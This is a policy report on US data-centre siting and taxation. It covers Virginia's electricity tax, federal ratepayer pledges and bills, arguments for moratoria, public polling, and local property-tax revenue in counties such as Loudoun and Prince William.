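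Taxing electricity has a clear advantage over repealing the exemption. Uptime Institute, a data-centre research and certification company, notes that the tax preserves the incentive for new investment while collecting more from sites that are already running. It also notes that companies cannot avoid the tax by generating their own power. But electricity use is a crude measure of the burden on neighbours, because a site with gas turbines next to houses pays the same rate as a solar-powered site far from any town.

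The Data Center Coalition responded that "Virginia is no longer a reliable partner". The senators still got up to $1.2 billion over two years from an industry that had predicted ruin for the state's investment. Other hosts should be careful about copying them, because Virginia's existing cluster gives companies reasons to stay that a rural county cannot offer.

The settlement is also temporary. The budget required the Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy, made up of six senators and six delegates, to study the exemption and recommend any changes by 15 December 2026. Its remit includes other states' policies, environmental effects and new ways to raise money from the industry (Virginia House Appropriations Committee, *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*). By 5 December it had not published its recommendations. In October one member, Delegate Vivian Watts, said, "We have leverage we never had before"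 (Kutner 2026, *Tensions between House and Sen. Lucas flare at meeting on data center*). In November the legislature's audit staff estimated that the exemption returns 22 cents in state tax for every dollar it saves companies, not counting local taxes (Potomac Local News 2026, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*). The legislature will still have to decide what to do, and senators intend to keep seeking repeal (Andrews 2026, *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax*).

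### Federal action and company promises

President Trump wants companies to build quickly but to pay for their own power. On 4 March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI accepted the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" enough new generation for their needs, and to pay for the grid upgrades their data centres require and for the power set aside for them, even if they do not use that power. They also agreed to hire and train local people and, whenever possible, to make their backup generators available during shortages.

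The commitments are not enforceable as they stand. The White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) calls them national policy but sets no penalty, deadline or inspection. The companies will "voluntarily negotiate" separate rates with utilities and state governments, so each is bound only when it signs a contract or a regulator imposes the terms. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that some of the companies had already made similar promises. Colocation landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty are not among the seven signatories.

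Energy experts think the Pledge is unlikely to protect households from all the price increases that data centres cause, even if every company keeps it (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his 'build your own power plant' pledge*). One reason may be that the Pledge does not require the new power plants to open before the data centres do. Until the plants open, the data centres would compete with everyone else for existing supply. Trump said that the commitments would give the companies "some PR help" against local opposition.

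The Ratepayer Protection Act would have the force of law but would require less of the companies. A House committee advanced it in July 2026, according to *Bill to protect households from data center energy costs advances in House* (Merino, 2026), and the full House had passed it by a wide margin by mid-September. It would require state regulators to consider making data centres cover the cost of the electricity they use. Critics object that regulators would only have to consider such a rule. A commission could comply by holding hearings and then rejecting the rule, and data centres in that state would pay nothing extra.

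Congress used this approach in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which required state commissions to consider a list of standards for electricity rates but left them free to reject them. The method respects the states' authority over retail electricity prices. It also makes reluctant commissions hold a public debate, which gives consumer groups a chance to make their case, but it cannot guarantee that commissions will adopt the standards. The bill would also need to pass the Senate before it could take effect. Two Virginia Democrats, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, have introduced their own legislation on the industry, according to Heckt (2026), in *Virginia’s federal lawmakers lock in on regulating data centers*.

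Individual companies have also made promises. Goetzel and colleagues describe Microsoft's "Community-First AI Infrastructure" programme, which combines spending on local training, jobs and charities with commitments to cap electricity and water demand. OpenAI says its campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, will create more than 1,000 long-term jobs and restore more water than it uses. Public promises like these put a company's reputation at stake, which matters if it wants approval in the next town. But a community that is relying on those jobs needs a firmer commitment. It could, for example, write the number into a development agreement and require a payment for each year the company falls short.

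## The case for pausing or refusing data centres

Opponents of data centres range from residents who cannot sleep because of the noise to members of Congress who want to slow artificial intelligence. They often campaign together but make different arguments, so a concession that satisfies some may do nothing for others. Quieter cooling fans, for example, would satisfy some neighbours but not someone who thinks Congress should regulate AI before companies build more computers for it.

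### Harm to neighbours

Residents' groups and environmental organisations argue that people who live beside a data centre suffer harms that its customers do not. Route Fifty's *Local governments race to attract data centers* (2026) describes noise and pollution from air conditioners and backup generators, and strain on water and power supplies. It adds that power lines and water works take up land, as do the buildings themselves. Farmland has become a bigger issue in this dispute because most planned sites are in rural areas.

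Some environmental groups object mainly to the industry's scale. In OPB's *Virginia is for … data centers?* (2025), Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council says Virginia's largest utility would have to add 40 GW for data centres, which would "almost triple our entire grid for one industry". The Data Center Coalition replies that everything people do online depends on these buildings.

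Environmental-justice organisations add that polluting projects tend to go where residents have the least power to stop them. In 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, threatened to sue Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines at its data centre in southwest Memphis, near mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had heavy industry. The NAACP alleged that xAI was running the turbines without the required air permits.

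Many of these harms are reasons to regulate a data centre rather than refuse it. A county can limit noise at the property line, require cleaner generators and keep the site away from houses. João Ferreira, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Route Fifty that such rules can make data centres an investment that benefits the community. The rules can deal well with noise and generator pollution if the county enforces them, but no permit condition can restore the farmland under a 3,000-acre campus.

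### Air pollution and climate damage

Much of a data centre's pollution comes from distant power plants. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates the monetary cost of that pollution. Muller, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the capacity of about 2,800 data centres operating in 2025 and assumed that they ran at 55% of it on average, which gave 251 terawatt-hours of electricity. Muller then multiplied each site's electricity use by the average emissions of the power plants in its region to calculate the tons of each pollutant.

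An air-quality model then estimated how much fine-particle pollution those emissions added in each county and how many early deaths it caused. Muller valued each death at roughly $10 million, a standard figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of dying. Each ton of carbon dioxide counted as about $190 of worldwide harm, a Biden administration estimate.

The damage came to $24.6 billion for the year, with $20 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution. The estimate falls to about $10 billion if a ton of carbon dioxide does $50 of harm, and rises to about $33 billion if data centres run at 75% of capacity. The central estimate is about 5% of the industry's contribution to gross domestic product (GDP), but the ratio varies widely between states. In North Dakota, the damage was more than five times what the industry added to the state's output. Cryptocurrency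 mines, which Muller counts as data centres, caused a quarter of the national damage.

In Virginia the damage is estimated at 9.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than eight times the state's new electricity tax on data centres. But most of that is climate damage, which falls on the whole world over many years, so it is a better argument for a national carbon policy than for a single county to refuse a data centre. The estimate also leaves out noise, water and farmland, so it doesn't show whether a particular project would leave its neighbours worse off. Even for emissions it could be too low, because Muller assumes that data centres use the average mix of power in their region. If new data centres keep old coal plants running, each kilowatt-hour does more harm.

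Muller also compared the damage with the possible benefits of AI. If AI accounts for 15% of data centres' electricity, it caused $3.7 billion of the damage. That would be 2.4% of the gain if AI raised American GDP by 0.5%, or about 12% if it raised GDP by only 0.1%. Muller calls these calculations provisional, and the 15% is the weakest number in them. But even at four times that share, the damage would be about a tenth of a 0.5% gain. Pollution alone is therefore a weak reason to halt AI data centres, unless AI brings very little economic benefit. The comparison leaves out any harm that AI itself might do, and the people who breathe the pollution may get little of the gain.

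### The value of waiting

Supporters of temporary moratoria, including many local officials, argue that a data centre and its power lines may stand for decades, and that a county cannot easily reverse its approval but can still grant it later if it waits. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) adds that a pause could force companies and policymakers to answer questions about costs, water and who benefits.

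Economists use the same reasoning about any investment that is hard to reverse. Suppose a county thinks a project is equally likely to leave it $100 million better off or $80 million worse off. Approving it now is worth $10 million on average. If a year of study would show which outcome to expect, the county could wait and approve the project only if the result was good. Waiting would be worth $47.5 million on average, after deducting 5% for the delay. The county should therefore wait unless it thinks the chance of losing the project during that year is above 79%.

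If the county is 80% sure that the project is good, approval is worth $64 million and waiting is worth $76 million. A 16% chance that the company will leave is then enough to make immediate approval the better choice. The case for a pause is therefore much stronger in a county that knows little about data centres, or has a site the company could not easily replace, than in one that has hosted them for years.

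The example also assumes that the county learns something during the moratorium. A year is long enough to write a noise ordinance, study the accounts of places such as Loudoun County or find out what the utility will charge, but not to find out whether companies will still want the building in 2045. If nobody uses the moratorium for research or rule-writing, it delays the tax revenue and leaves the county no less uncertain.

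### The right to refuse

Some opponents believe that the people who will live with a project should decide whether it is built, and that they need no economic justification for refusing it, so these opponents are not seeking a better offer. Many conservatives have long made this argument for local control of land, and some now disagree with their own party's leaders over data centres.

Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, describes one such dispute in heavily Republican Montgomery County, Missouri. The state's Republican governor announced a $15 billion Google data centre in New Florence, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, and the White House joined in the celebration. Residents were already suing the county to stop an Amazon project across the road. Sabrina Cope, an organiser with Preserve Montgomery County, said local people were "turning up their nose at the White House's support".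 President Trump has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar (2026).

One difficulty with the argument is that a rule leaving the decision to local government would not have protected the Missouri residents, who are suing their own county. A referendum would show what most residents want, but it could still override a farmer who wants to sell, and conservatives usually value property rights too.

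The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, asked more than 3,200 adults to imagine a deal in which every local resident would get a one-time tax rebate. Among the 2,642 who did not already support a local data centre, the median rebate needed to win support was $10,000, but 22% would require more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, or 0.6% of the price of a 1 GW site in Epoch AI's model. Existing supporters and those won over by the payment would together form a majority of nearly 60%.

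The question was hypothetical, and people may name a different price when a company makes a real offer. Still, most opposition seems to be open to negotiation. The size of the majority does not matter to those who regard refusal as a right. Elena Schlossberg, a Virginia campaigner, goes further than local control and does not want data centres built elsewhere either. In Sierra Club's *The Fight Over Data Centers*, she rejects the label "not in my backyard" and prefers NOTE, for "Not Over There, Either".

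### Slowing AI until Congress acts

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, want to halt data centres mainly because of what companies will do with them. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, Sanders argues that Congress is "way behind where it should be" in understanding AI. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by her office, lists government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and higher electricity bills among her reasons. She blames these harms on a lack of federal regulation and wants no more expansion until Congress provides that regulation. Concern about AI's effect on workers extends beyond the left to Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, according to Axios.

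Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors. The Senate bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, including projects already under construction. It covers any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 MW that use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack, because such equipment suits AI chips.

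The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met all of these conditions:

| Subject | What the laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| AI products | The federal government reviews and approves them before release |
| Workers | Policies prevent AI from displacing jobs, and the public shares the wealth that AI companies generate |
| Electricity and environment | New AI data centres do not raise consumers' bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment |
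| Communities | Those affected can approve or reject each project |
| Subsidies and jobs | New AI data centres get no government subsidy and create union jobs |
| Ending the halt | The law expressly says that the moratorium is over |

Some of these conditions would be very hard to meet. Almost any large building does some harm to the environment, and no government knows how to guarantee that a new technology will displace nobody. Congress could amend the law to end the moratorium whenever it had the votes. But opponents of data centres would already have their halt, and a divided Congress might leave it in place for years.

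The ban on upgrades could matter as much as the ban on building. The bill does not define "upgrading". If it includes regularly replacing old servers with newer ones, existing AI data centres would gradually fall behind as well.

Sanders cites warnings from AI industry leaders and an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Anyone who accepts a risk of that size can reasonably consider the loss of a data centre minor by comparison. The case for a pause then depends on whether stopping American construction would reduce the risk. The bill quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as willing to support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, a condition that a pause by the United States alone would not meet.

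The bill would partly address this problem by banning exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws, but it could not stop China from using chips made in China.

PBS News' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them.

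### What the public thinks

Most Americans do not want a data centre near them. In the most widely quoted poll, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71% opposed one, compared with 53% who opposed a local nuclear power plant. Other polls have put opposition anywhere from 34% to 75%, partly because they ask different questions. The survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) let people say they neither supported nor opposed a project. A survey by the consultancy Public First and the technology think tank ITIF, reported in Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026), asked about ten possible developments, and data centres came last.

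| Poll | Date (2026) | What it asked about | Oppose | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March | "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence" | 71% | 27% |
| Milltown Partners | May | A data centre near the respondent's home | 34% | 38% |
| National Security Institute | June | "a new data center in your local area", also to support AI, with "no opinion" as an option | 65% | Under 20% |
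| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July | New data centres in the respondent's area, with "neither" as an option | 61% | 14% |
| Public First and ITIF | August | A new data centre in the respondent's community | 46% | 26% |

An earlier Annenberg survey, in February and March, found 49% opposed, while Gallup found 71% at about the same time. Many people evidently lean against data centres but choose a neutral answer when one is offered. Strong opposition varies much less between surveys, at 48% in Gallup's, 45% in the National Security Institute's and 44% in Annenberg's second. The share strongly opposed is probably the best guide to how many people might attend a hearing. The Milltown result is an outlier, from a firm that advises AI companies and oversampled voters in five states with current projects.

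Opposition has also grown quickly. It rose by 12 points in about four months in Annenberg's surveys, and from just over 40% in autumn 2025 to more than 70% in May 2026 in Heatmap's polling. In November, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put it at 57%, but a single poll by a different firm does not show that public opinion has turned.

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. About a fifth mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Supporters mostly hoped for jobs, and only 13% mentioned tax revenue, the benefit that local officials stress most. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that, in Pew Research Center surveys, the share of respondents who called data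 centres mostly bad for nearby quality of life rose from 30% in January to 49% in August. Only 21% thought them mostly bad for local tax revenue.

Researchers disagree about how much of this opposition is about AI. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 44% said they would think about job losses from AI or automation when judging a local project. The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) describes an experiment that compared data centres with warehouses, landfills and nuclear plants. People judged the other facilities on their own merits, but judged data centres by their views of the AI industry. Harvard's Salata Institute, however, concluded that Americans judge data centres much like other large industrial projects.

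In Annenberg's surveys, views of AI hardly changed while opposition to local data centres jumped, and frequent users of AI opposed the centres about as much as people who never used it. Distrust of AI may explain why data centres are less popular than warehouses, but it is unlikely to explain the recent rise in opposition.

Support for a moratorium depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In Heatmap's May poll, a majority backed a nationwide halt, including 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans. But *Data Center National Polling* (2026), by ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, gave voters a choice between a moratorium and "clear rules" on transparency, community input and electricity bills. Voters preferred the rules by 57% to 23%. The wording favoured the rules, since few people object to clear rules. Yet when the same poll described a project that disclosed its electricity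 use, paid for its grid connection and went through public review, only 24% still wanted to stop it. So between a fifth and a quarter of the public seem to reject data centres on almost any terms, while most other opponents would accept strict conditions.

### What delay costs, and who pays it

Supporters of data centres reply that a county that waits a year gives up a year of tax revenue and construction work, and may lose the project altogether. Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, compares data centres to the highways that made cars useful, and says that blocking them would reduce investment in the country and make it less competitive. On Muller's figures, AI's benefits could easily exceed its pollution costs, so a long national halt could cause a large economic loss. The size of that loss depends on how much AI companies could still achieve with the computers they already have.

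The other common reply is that a refused project will go where the rules are weaker. How often that happens matters much more to some arguments against data centres than to others. If residents object to noise or the loss of farmland, their problem is solved when the project moves, though people elsewhere may then face it. The right to refuse a project also does not depend on where the company goes next. But a county that delays a decision to get better information loses the chance to use it if the project goes elsewhere.

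The effect of refusing a data centre on climate change depends on where the project goes instead. Muller estimates that a megawatt-hour of data-centre electricity does $66 of damage in Oregon and $152 in Iowa. If Oregon refused a project and it moved to Iowa, the damage would more than double, while a move from Iowa to Oregon would cut it by more than half.

Moving data centres elsewhere weakens the argument for slowing AI the most, because a model trained in another state or country poses much the same risks. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez therefore want a national halt with export controls instead of a series of local bans. Many voters seem willing to accept some data centres moving abroad. In a Rainey Center poll, 48% wanted the country to put local concerns about electricity and water first even if more data centres went overseas, while 28% wanted to make building at home easier.

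## How much tax a host county or city collects

Both sides of the permitting debate cite Loudoun County, Virginia, which has about half of the state's data-centre industry. Tax revenue from data centres has helped the county build schools and lower the tax rate on homes. That revenue depends on a high tax on servers and on companies continuing to buy them, so Loudoun's experience is harder to apply to a county considering its first project.

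### Loudoun's revenue

The published totals for Loudoun's data-centre revenue differ mainly because they cover different years, taxes and places.

In fiscal 2018 Loudoun County's tax on business computer equipment alone brought in $195 million, according to Data Center Frontier's *The Data Center Dividend* (2019). JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission, puts data-centre revenue in fiscal 2023 at $733 million, mainly from property taxes on buildings and equipment. *Data Centers in Loudoun County, VA Created Significant Tax Reductions for Residents* (2026), an article by the advocacy group Independent Women, gives $875 million for 2024. Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, expects $1.2 billion in 2026, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*. The largest totals, in the Northern Virginia Technology Council's *2026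 Virginia Data Center Report*, cover the whole region.

| Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018 | $195 million | Loudoun's tax on business computer equipment | Data Center Frontier |
| Fiscal 2023 | $733 million | Loudoun's local tax revenue from data centres | JLARC |
| 2024 | $875 million | Loudoun's local tax revenue from data centres | Independent Women |
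| 2026 (expected) | $1.2 billion | Loudoun's tax revenue from data centres | SWVA Today |
| 2024 | $1.3 billion | Property taxes from data centres across Northern Virginia | NVTC |
| 2024 | $2.0 billion | The same, plus local taxes from the other business that data centres support | NVTC |

The regional and county figures are consistent. Loudoun's $875 million and neighbouring Prince William County's $294 million leave about $150 million of the $1.3 billion for the region's other hosts. The $2.0 billion figure, by contrast, depends on a model of how much other business would disappear without data centres.

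Revenue figures can differ more because of the year they cover than because of which taxes they count. Olney Enterprise's *How Much Revenue Do Data Centers Generate For Local Governments?* gives Prince William's revenue as $166 million in 2023, while JLARC gives $110 million for fiscal 2023. Both figures are correct, because Prince William records its property taxes in the fiscal year after the tax year, and JLARC's figure matches the county's own total for tax year 2022. Revenue grew by half in a year, so the one-year mismatch produces a gap of more than $50 million.

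Data centres provided 31% of Loudoun's local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, by JLARC's count. A civic group's budget analysis, Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget* (2026), puts them at 45% of local taxes in fiscal 2027, and at 69% of that year's increase. Both sources measure against local taxes, and on that basis the county's dependence has grown by nearly half in four years. The 38% that supporters often quote is a share of the general fund, according to Rizer's *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (2025). That fund also contains money that isn't local tax, so the 38% can't be compared with the other two shares.

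### What homeowners gained

Loudoun lowered its real property tax rate from about $1.14 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, but a house that gained 42% in value over those years would owe as much as before. In 2026 the county kept the rate at $0.805, and officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about $141 because values had risen, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. The board cut the tax on vehicles to offset the increase, but left the rate on data-centre equipment at $4.15 per $100.

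The better comparison is with what residents would have paid without the data centres. NVTC estimates that Loudoun would have needed a rate of $1.537 to replace the revenue. County officials, quoted in Bader's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*, say more cautiously that the rate would probably be above $1. For an illustrative $700,000 house, NVTC's figure implies a saving of about $5,100 a year, while a rate of exactly $1 implies about $1,400.

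NVTC's estimate is probably too high as a measure of tax relief, because it assumes that Loudoun would have spent just as much without data-centre revenue. Spending by county departments has grown by an average of 10% a year since fiscal 2023, according to Loudoun Coalition, and Rizer credits data centres with paying for 32 schools. Without data centres, the county would probably have had higher taxes and fewer new services. Residents benefited from both uses of the money, but the part spent on new services did not lower their taxes.

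### How the tax on servers shrinks

Until 2025 Loudoun taxed servers on 50% of their original cost in the first year, then 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The county's Commissioner of the Revenue, Robert Wertz, hired consultants to compare these percentages with market values and adopted a new schedule for 2026, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun Business Tax Assessment Schedule Changes Effective Jan. 1*. DMA's *Virginia Loudoun County Property Tax Updates*, from a tax consultancy, lists the old and new percentages. At $4.15 per $100, servers that cost $1 billion would owe these amounts:

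| Year | Old schedule | Tax | Schedule since 2026 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | $20.75 million | 60% | $24.90 million |
| Second | 40% | $16.60 million | 45% | $18.68 million |
| Third | 30% | $12.45 million | 30% | $12.45 million |
| Fourth | 20% | $8.30 million | 15% | $6.23 million |
| Fifth | 10% | $4.15 million | 10% | $4.15 million |
| Five-year total | | $62.25 million | | $66.40 million |

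The new schedule raises slightly more over five years but collects more of it early. By the fifth year the annual tax has fallen by five-sixths, and from the sixth year on it is about $2 million a year.

In a county with many data-centre companies, steady purchases of new servers can mask this decline. Suppose the companies in a county buy $1 billion of servers every year and keep each batch for six years. Under Loudoun's current rules, the county would collect about $68 million every year, because each new batch makes up for the value the older ones lose. If the companies bought nothing for one year and kept all their old servers, the tax would fall by a third, to about $46 million, even though no company had closed a data centre or dismissed a worker. A county with a single site is more exposed, since one owner may fill the building at once and then buy little for years.

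Loudoun has already had trouble forecasting the tax. In fiscal 2018 it collected $40 million more from computer equipment than it had budgeted. A later year's estimate was too high because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mainly due to grid problems, and the following year's was too low. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund* reports that officials responded by considering a reserve of more than $70 million. That is about three weeks of data-centre tax at the 2026 level of revenue, which would cover a forecasting error but not a year in which companies stopped buying equipment.

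A safer precaution is to avoid spending all the money on permanent commitments. Loudoun Coalition describes a new county strategy of paying for roads, schools and other buildings with "excess" data-centre taxes instead of borrowing. Local taxes are to provide $1.25 billion of the latest six-year construction plan, up from $903 million in the plan two years earlier. If revenue falls, the county can postpone a road more easily than it can dismiss teachers. The coalition says the county board recognises that the data-centre buildout is coming to an end.

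Companies are also keeping their servers longer. Prince William County's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026) says that they now replace them every five or six years, up from three or four, and welcomes this as a source of stability. Longer cycles do make revenue steadier, but they also reduce it. Under Loudoun's schedule, $1 billion of servers brings in an average of $15.6 million a year if the owner replaces them every four years, and $11.4 million if every six. Specialised AI chips may slow this decline, since Prince William finds that companies replace them sooner than the rest of the server.

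### Prince William's higher rates

Prince William County began with a much lower tax on servers. From 2012 to 2019 it charged $1.25 per $100 on computer equipment, about a third of its rate on other business equipment. The county's *Data Center Fiscal Impact Analysis* (2022) concluded that the discount had probably helped the industry grow, but that fibre, power, land and closeness to customers mattered as much or more. At the time, the county intended to raise the rate gradually to $2.00, but it later raised it far above that.

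| Tax year | Rate on computer equipment, per $100 | Tax on data centres' computer equipment | Their real property tax | Total, with other taxes and fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $1.25 | $9.1 million | $6.1 million | $22.9 million |
| 2019 | $1.25 | $20.3 million | $20.8 million | $53.2 million |
| 2022 | $1.65 | $40.4 million | $47.3 million | $110.8 million |
| 2023 | $2.15 | $66.4 million | $75.4 million | $166.4 million |
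| 2024 | $3.70 | $123.9 million | $144.2 million | $293.7 million |
| 2025 | $4.15 | $218.1 million | $221.8 million | $465.9 million |

Much of this growth came from the county board raising the tax rate rather than from new data centres. Revenue from computer equipment rose by 87% in 2024, but the rate rose by 72%, so the taxable value grew by only about 8%. In 2025, by contrast, the rate rose by 12% and the taxable value by 57%. The equipment brought in $218 million that year, but would have brought in $66 million at the 2019 rate.

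For 2026 the board raised the rate again, to $4.50, and cut the real property rate from $0.906 to $0.865. The sponsor describes this combination in Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* as moving the burden from residents to data centres.

The increases have not visibly stopped construction. At the end of 2025, 17 data-centre buildings were under construction in the county. But companies had bought the land and planned many of those projects before the rate reached $3.70, so the effect on where they build next may not show for several years. A county with no long-term tax agreement can start with a low rate and raise it once the industry has arrived, as this one did.

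Prince William's dependence has grown quickly too. Data centres supplied 7% of its local tax revenue in fiscal 2023, according to JLARC. Their $466 million in tax year 2025 equals about a quarter of the $1.78 billion in general property taxes forecast in Prince William County's *FY2027 Budget* (2026), though the two figures are for different years. Vacant land for future projects accounts for $5.2 billion of the roughly $22 billion in data-centre real estate, and its value is less secure than that of a working data centre. The county values the land at $2.3 million an acre before adjustments, based on recent prices paid by developers. If developers stopped competing for sites, the land could lose value before any existing building did.

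### Places that collect much less

The same equipment can bring in very different amounts of tax for different hosts. JLARC calculated that a data centre with $150 million of computer equipment would pay from $0.4 million to $10.8 million in tax over five years, depending on which Virginia county it was in. The counties all operate under the same state law, so the difference comes entirely from their own tax rates and depreciation schedules.

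Several localities chose low rates to attract the industry. Chesterfield County, in central Virginia, cut its tax rate on data centres by 86.6%, according to Chesterfield Business News' *Chesterfield County Cuts Data Center Tax Rate to Lowest In Virginia*. The county would need more than seven times as much equipment to collect the same tax as before. Fredericksburg and four surrounding counties agreed on a common rate of $1.25, less than a third of Loudoun's, Fredericksburg Free Press reports. On Loudoun's depreciation schedule, $1 billion of servers would yield $20 million in tax over five years at $1.25, compared with $66 million at Loudoun's rate.

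Culpeper County gives a tax rebate only to data centres in its technology zone that invest at least $10 million and hire at least ten people. Ten jobs is a small requirement for tax relief on equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

West Virginia state law reduces the taxable value of equipment further. Assessors must value qualifying high-technology equipment at 5% of its original cost, even when it is new, and then apply the tax rate to 60% of that value, according to *Tax Impact of Data Centers on Local Communities* (Muchow, 2026), an analysis for the state treasurer. This leaves 3% of the cost taxable, compared with 60% in Loudoun in the first year.

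| Host | Rate per $100 | Share of server cost taxed, first to fifth year | First-year tax on $1 billion | Five-year tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loudoun County, Virginia | $4.15 | 60, 45, 30, 15, 10% | $24.9 million | $66.4 million |
| Henrico County, Virginia | $2.60 | 50, 30, 20, 10, 10% | $13.0 million | $31.2 million |
| Berkeley County, West Virginia | $2.42 | 3% every year | $0.7 million | $3.6 million |
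| Ohio and Pennsylvania | None | None | $0 | $0 |

Henrico's terms come from its economic development authority, Henrico EDA, and Berkeley's from Muchow.

Berkeley County can still expect substantial revenue from buildings. Muchow estimates that a planned $10 billion project there, made up of a $4 billion facility and $6 billion of servers, would pay about $62.4 million a year in property tax, all but $4.4 million of it on the facility. Under Loudoun's rates, the same project would pay about $182 million in its first year, more than four-fifths of it on servers. By the fifth year, if the owner replaced nothing and the building held its value, the project would pay only $57 million in Loudoun, slightly less than in West Virginia. Berkeley's revenue would therefore be smaller at first but steadier, provided that assessors continue to value the building at cost. Muchow expects them to rely partly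 on the income the building earns, which could change the result.

### Why the money may leave the county

The local governments in Berkeley County would not keep all of the $62.4 million. West Virginia has a special formula for the data centres it certifies as "high impact", the same ones for which it overrides local zoning. The formula applies to the regular levy, the part of property tax that elected officials set without a referendum. For the Berkeley project this part comes to $34.1 million, which the state divides as follows:

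| Recipient | Share | Amount a year |
|---|---|---|
| State fund for reducing personal income tax | 50% | $17.0 million |
| The host's county commission | 30% | $10.2 million |
| All 55 county commissions, by population | 10% | $3.4 million |
| State economic grant fund | 5% | $1.7 million |
| State electric grid fund | 5% | $1.7 million |

The school board gets none of the regular levy, so its $28.3 million would come entirely from additional levies and bonds that local voters have approved. Together, the schools and the county commission would keep 62% of the total tax, compared with 63% in Putnam County, where Google plans a $7 billion project. These percentages depend on local votes. In a county without additional school levies, the schools would receive nothing from the project but would still serve any children its workers brought.

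Even a reduced share can be a large sum for a small government. Berkeley's county commission would have 33% more revenue, and Putnam's 45% more. The state can also defend the formula as fair, because a data centre's customers, power lines and pollution extend well beyond one county. But the formula gives taxpayers elsewhere part of the compensation, which weakens the case for local residents to accept the noise and the loss of land.

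Virginia shares the gains indirectly, through school funding. The state pays an average of 55% of basic school costs and localities pay 45%, but each locality's share depends on its ability to pay. Half of that measure is based on the value of the locality's taxable property. A data centre raises that value, so the state sends the county less school aid. NVTC's *2022 Virginia Data Center Report* (2022) estimates that without their data centres, Loudoun would have received $73 million more in state school aid in 2020 and Prince William $17.5 million more.

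NVTC correctly presents this as a benefit to other Virginia schools, but for the host it works like a tax. Based on the revenue implied by NVTC's figures, Loudoun lost about 15 cents of aid for each dollar it collected from data centres, and Prince William about 26 cents. Prince William may have lost more per dollar because it taxed servers at such a low rate at the time. A formula based on property values rather than tax collected can reduce a county's aid even if the county has given the company a low rate. Officials who negotiate an abatement should therefore work out the loss of aid first, since in a bad case it could cancel much of what the company still pays.

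Some states limit how fast a local government's total property tax revenue can grow. Suppose a county raises $50 million from $5 billion of property, a rate of 1%, and a data centre doubles the tax base. If the law limits growth in revenue to 2%, the county can raise $51 million, and the rate falls to 0.51%. Existing owners save nearly half their tax, but the county has only $1 million more to spend. Many of these laws make an exception for new construction, so the result depends on their wording. Without an exception, a promise that the data centre will pay for new schools is unlikely to be kept.

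Finally, the state can tax the same companies. Virginia's new electricity tax on data centres is to raise $600 million a year. Loudoun's sites use about half of the energy consumed by the state's data centres, so they may pay around $300 million of that. According to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*, part of the money will go towards transit deficits in Arlington and Alexandria. The state tax does not reduce Loudoun's own tax receipts, but the county may find it harder to raise its rates on companies that already pay the state more.

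### Whether a dollar of services brings back $26

Supporters often say that Loudoun receives $26 in tax from data centres for every dollar it spends on services for them. The claim appears in NVTC's *Virginia Data Centers Supported 78,140 Jobs and $31.4 Billion in Economic Output*, which gives a ratio of 13 to 1 for Prince William and says other developments, such as factories, rarely exceed 4 to 1. Loudoun's economic development office was a lead sponsor of the study behind these figures, along with the utility Dominion Energy.

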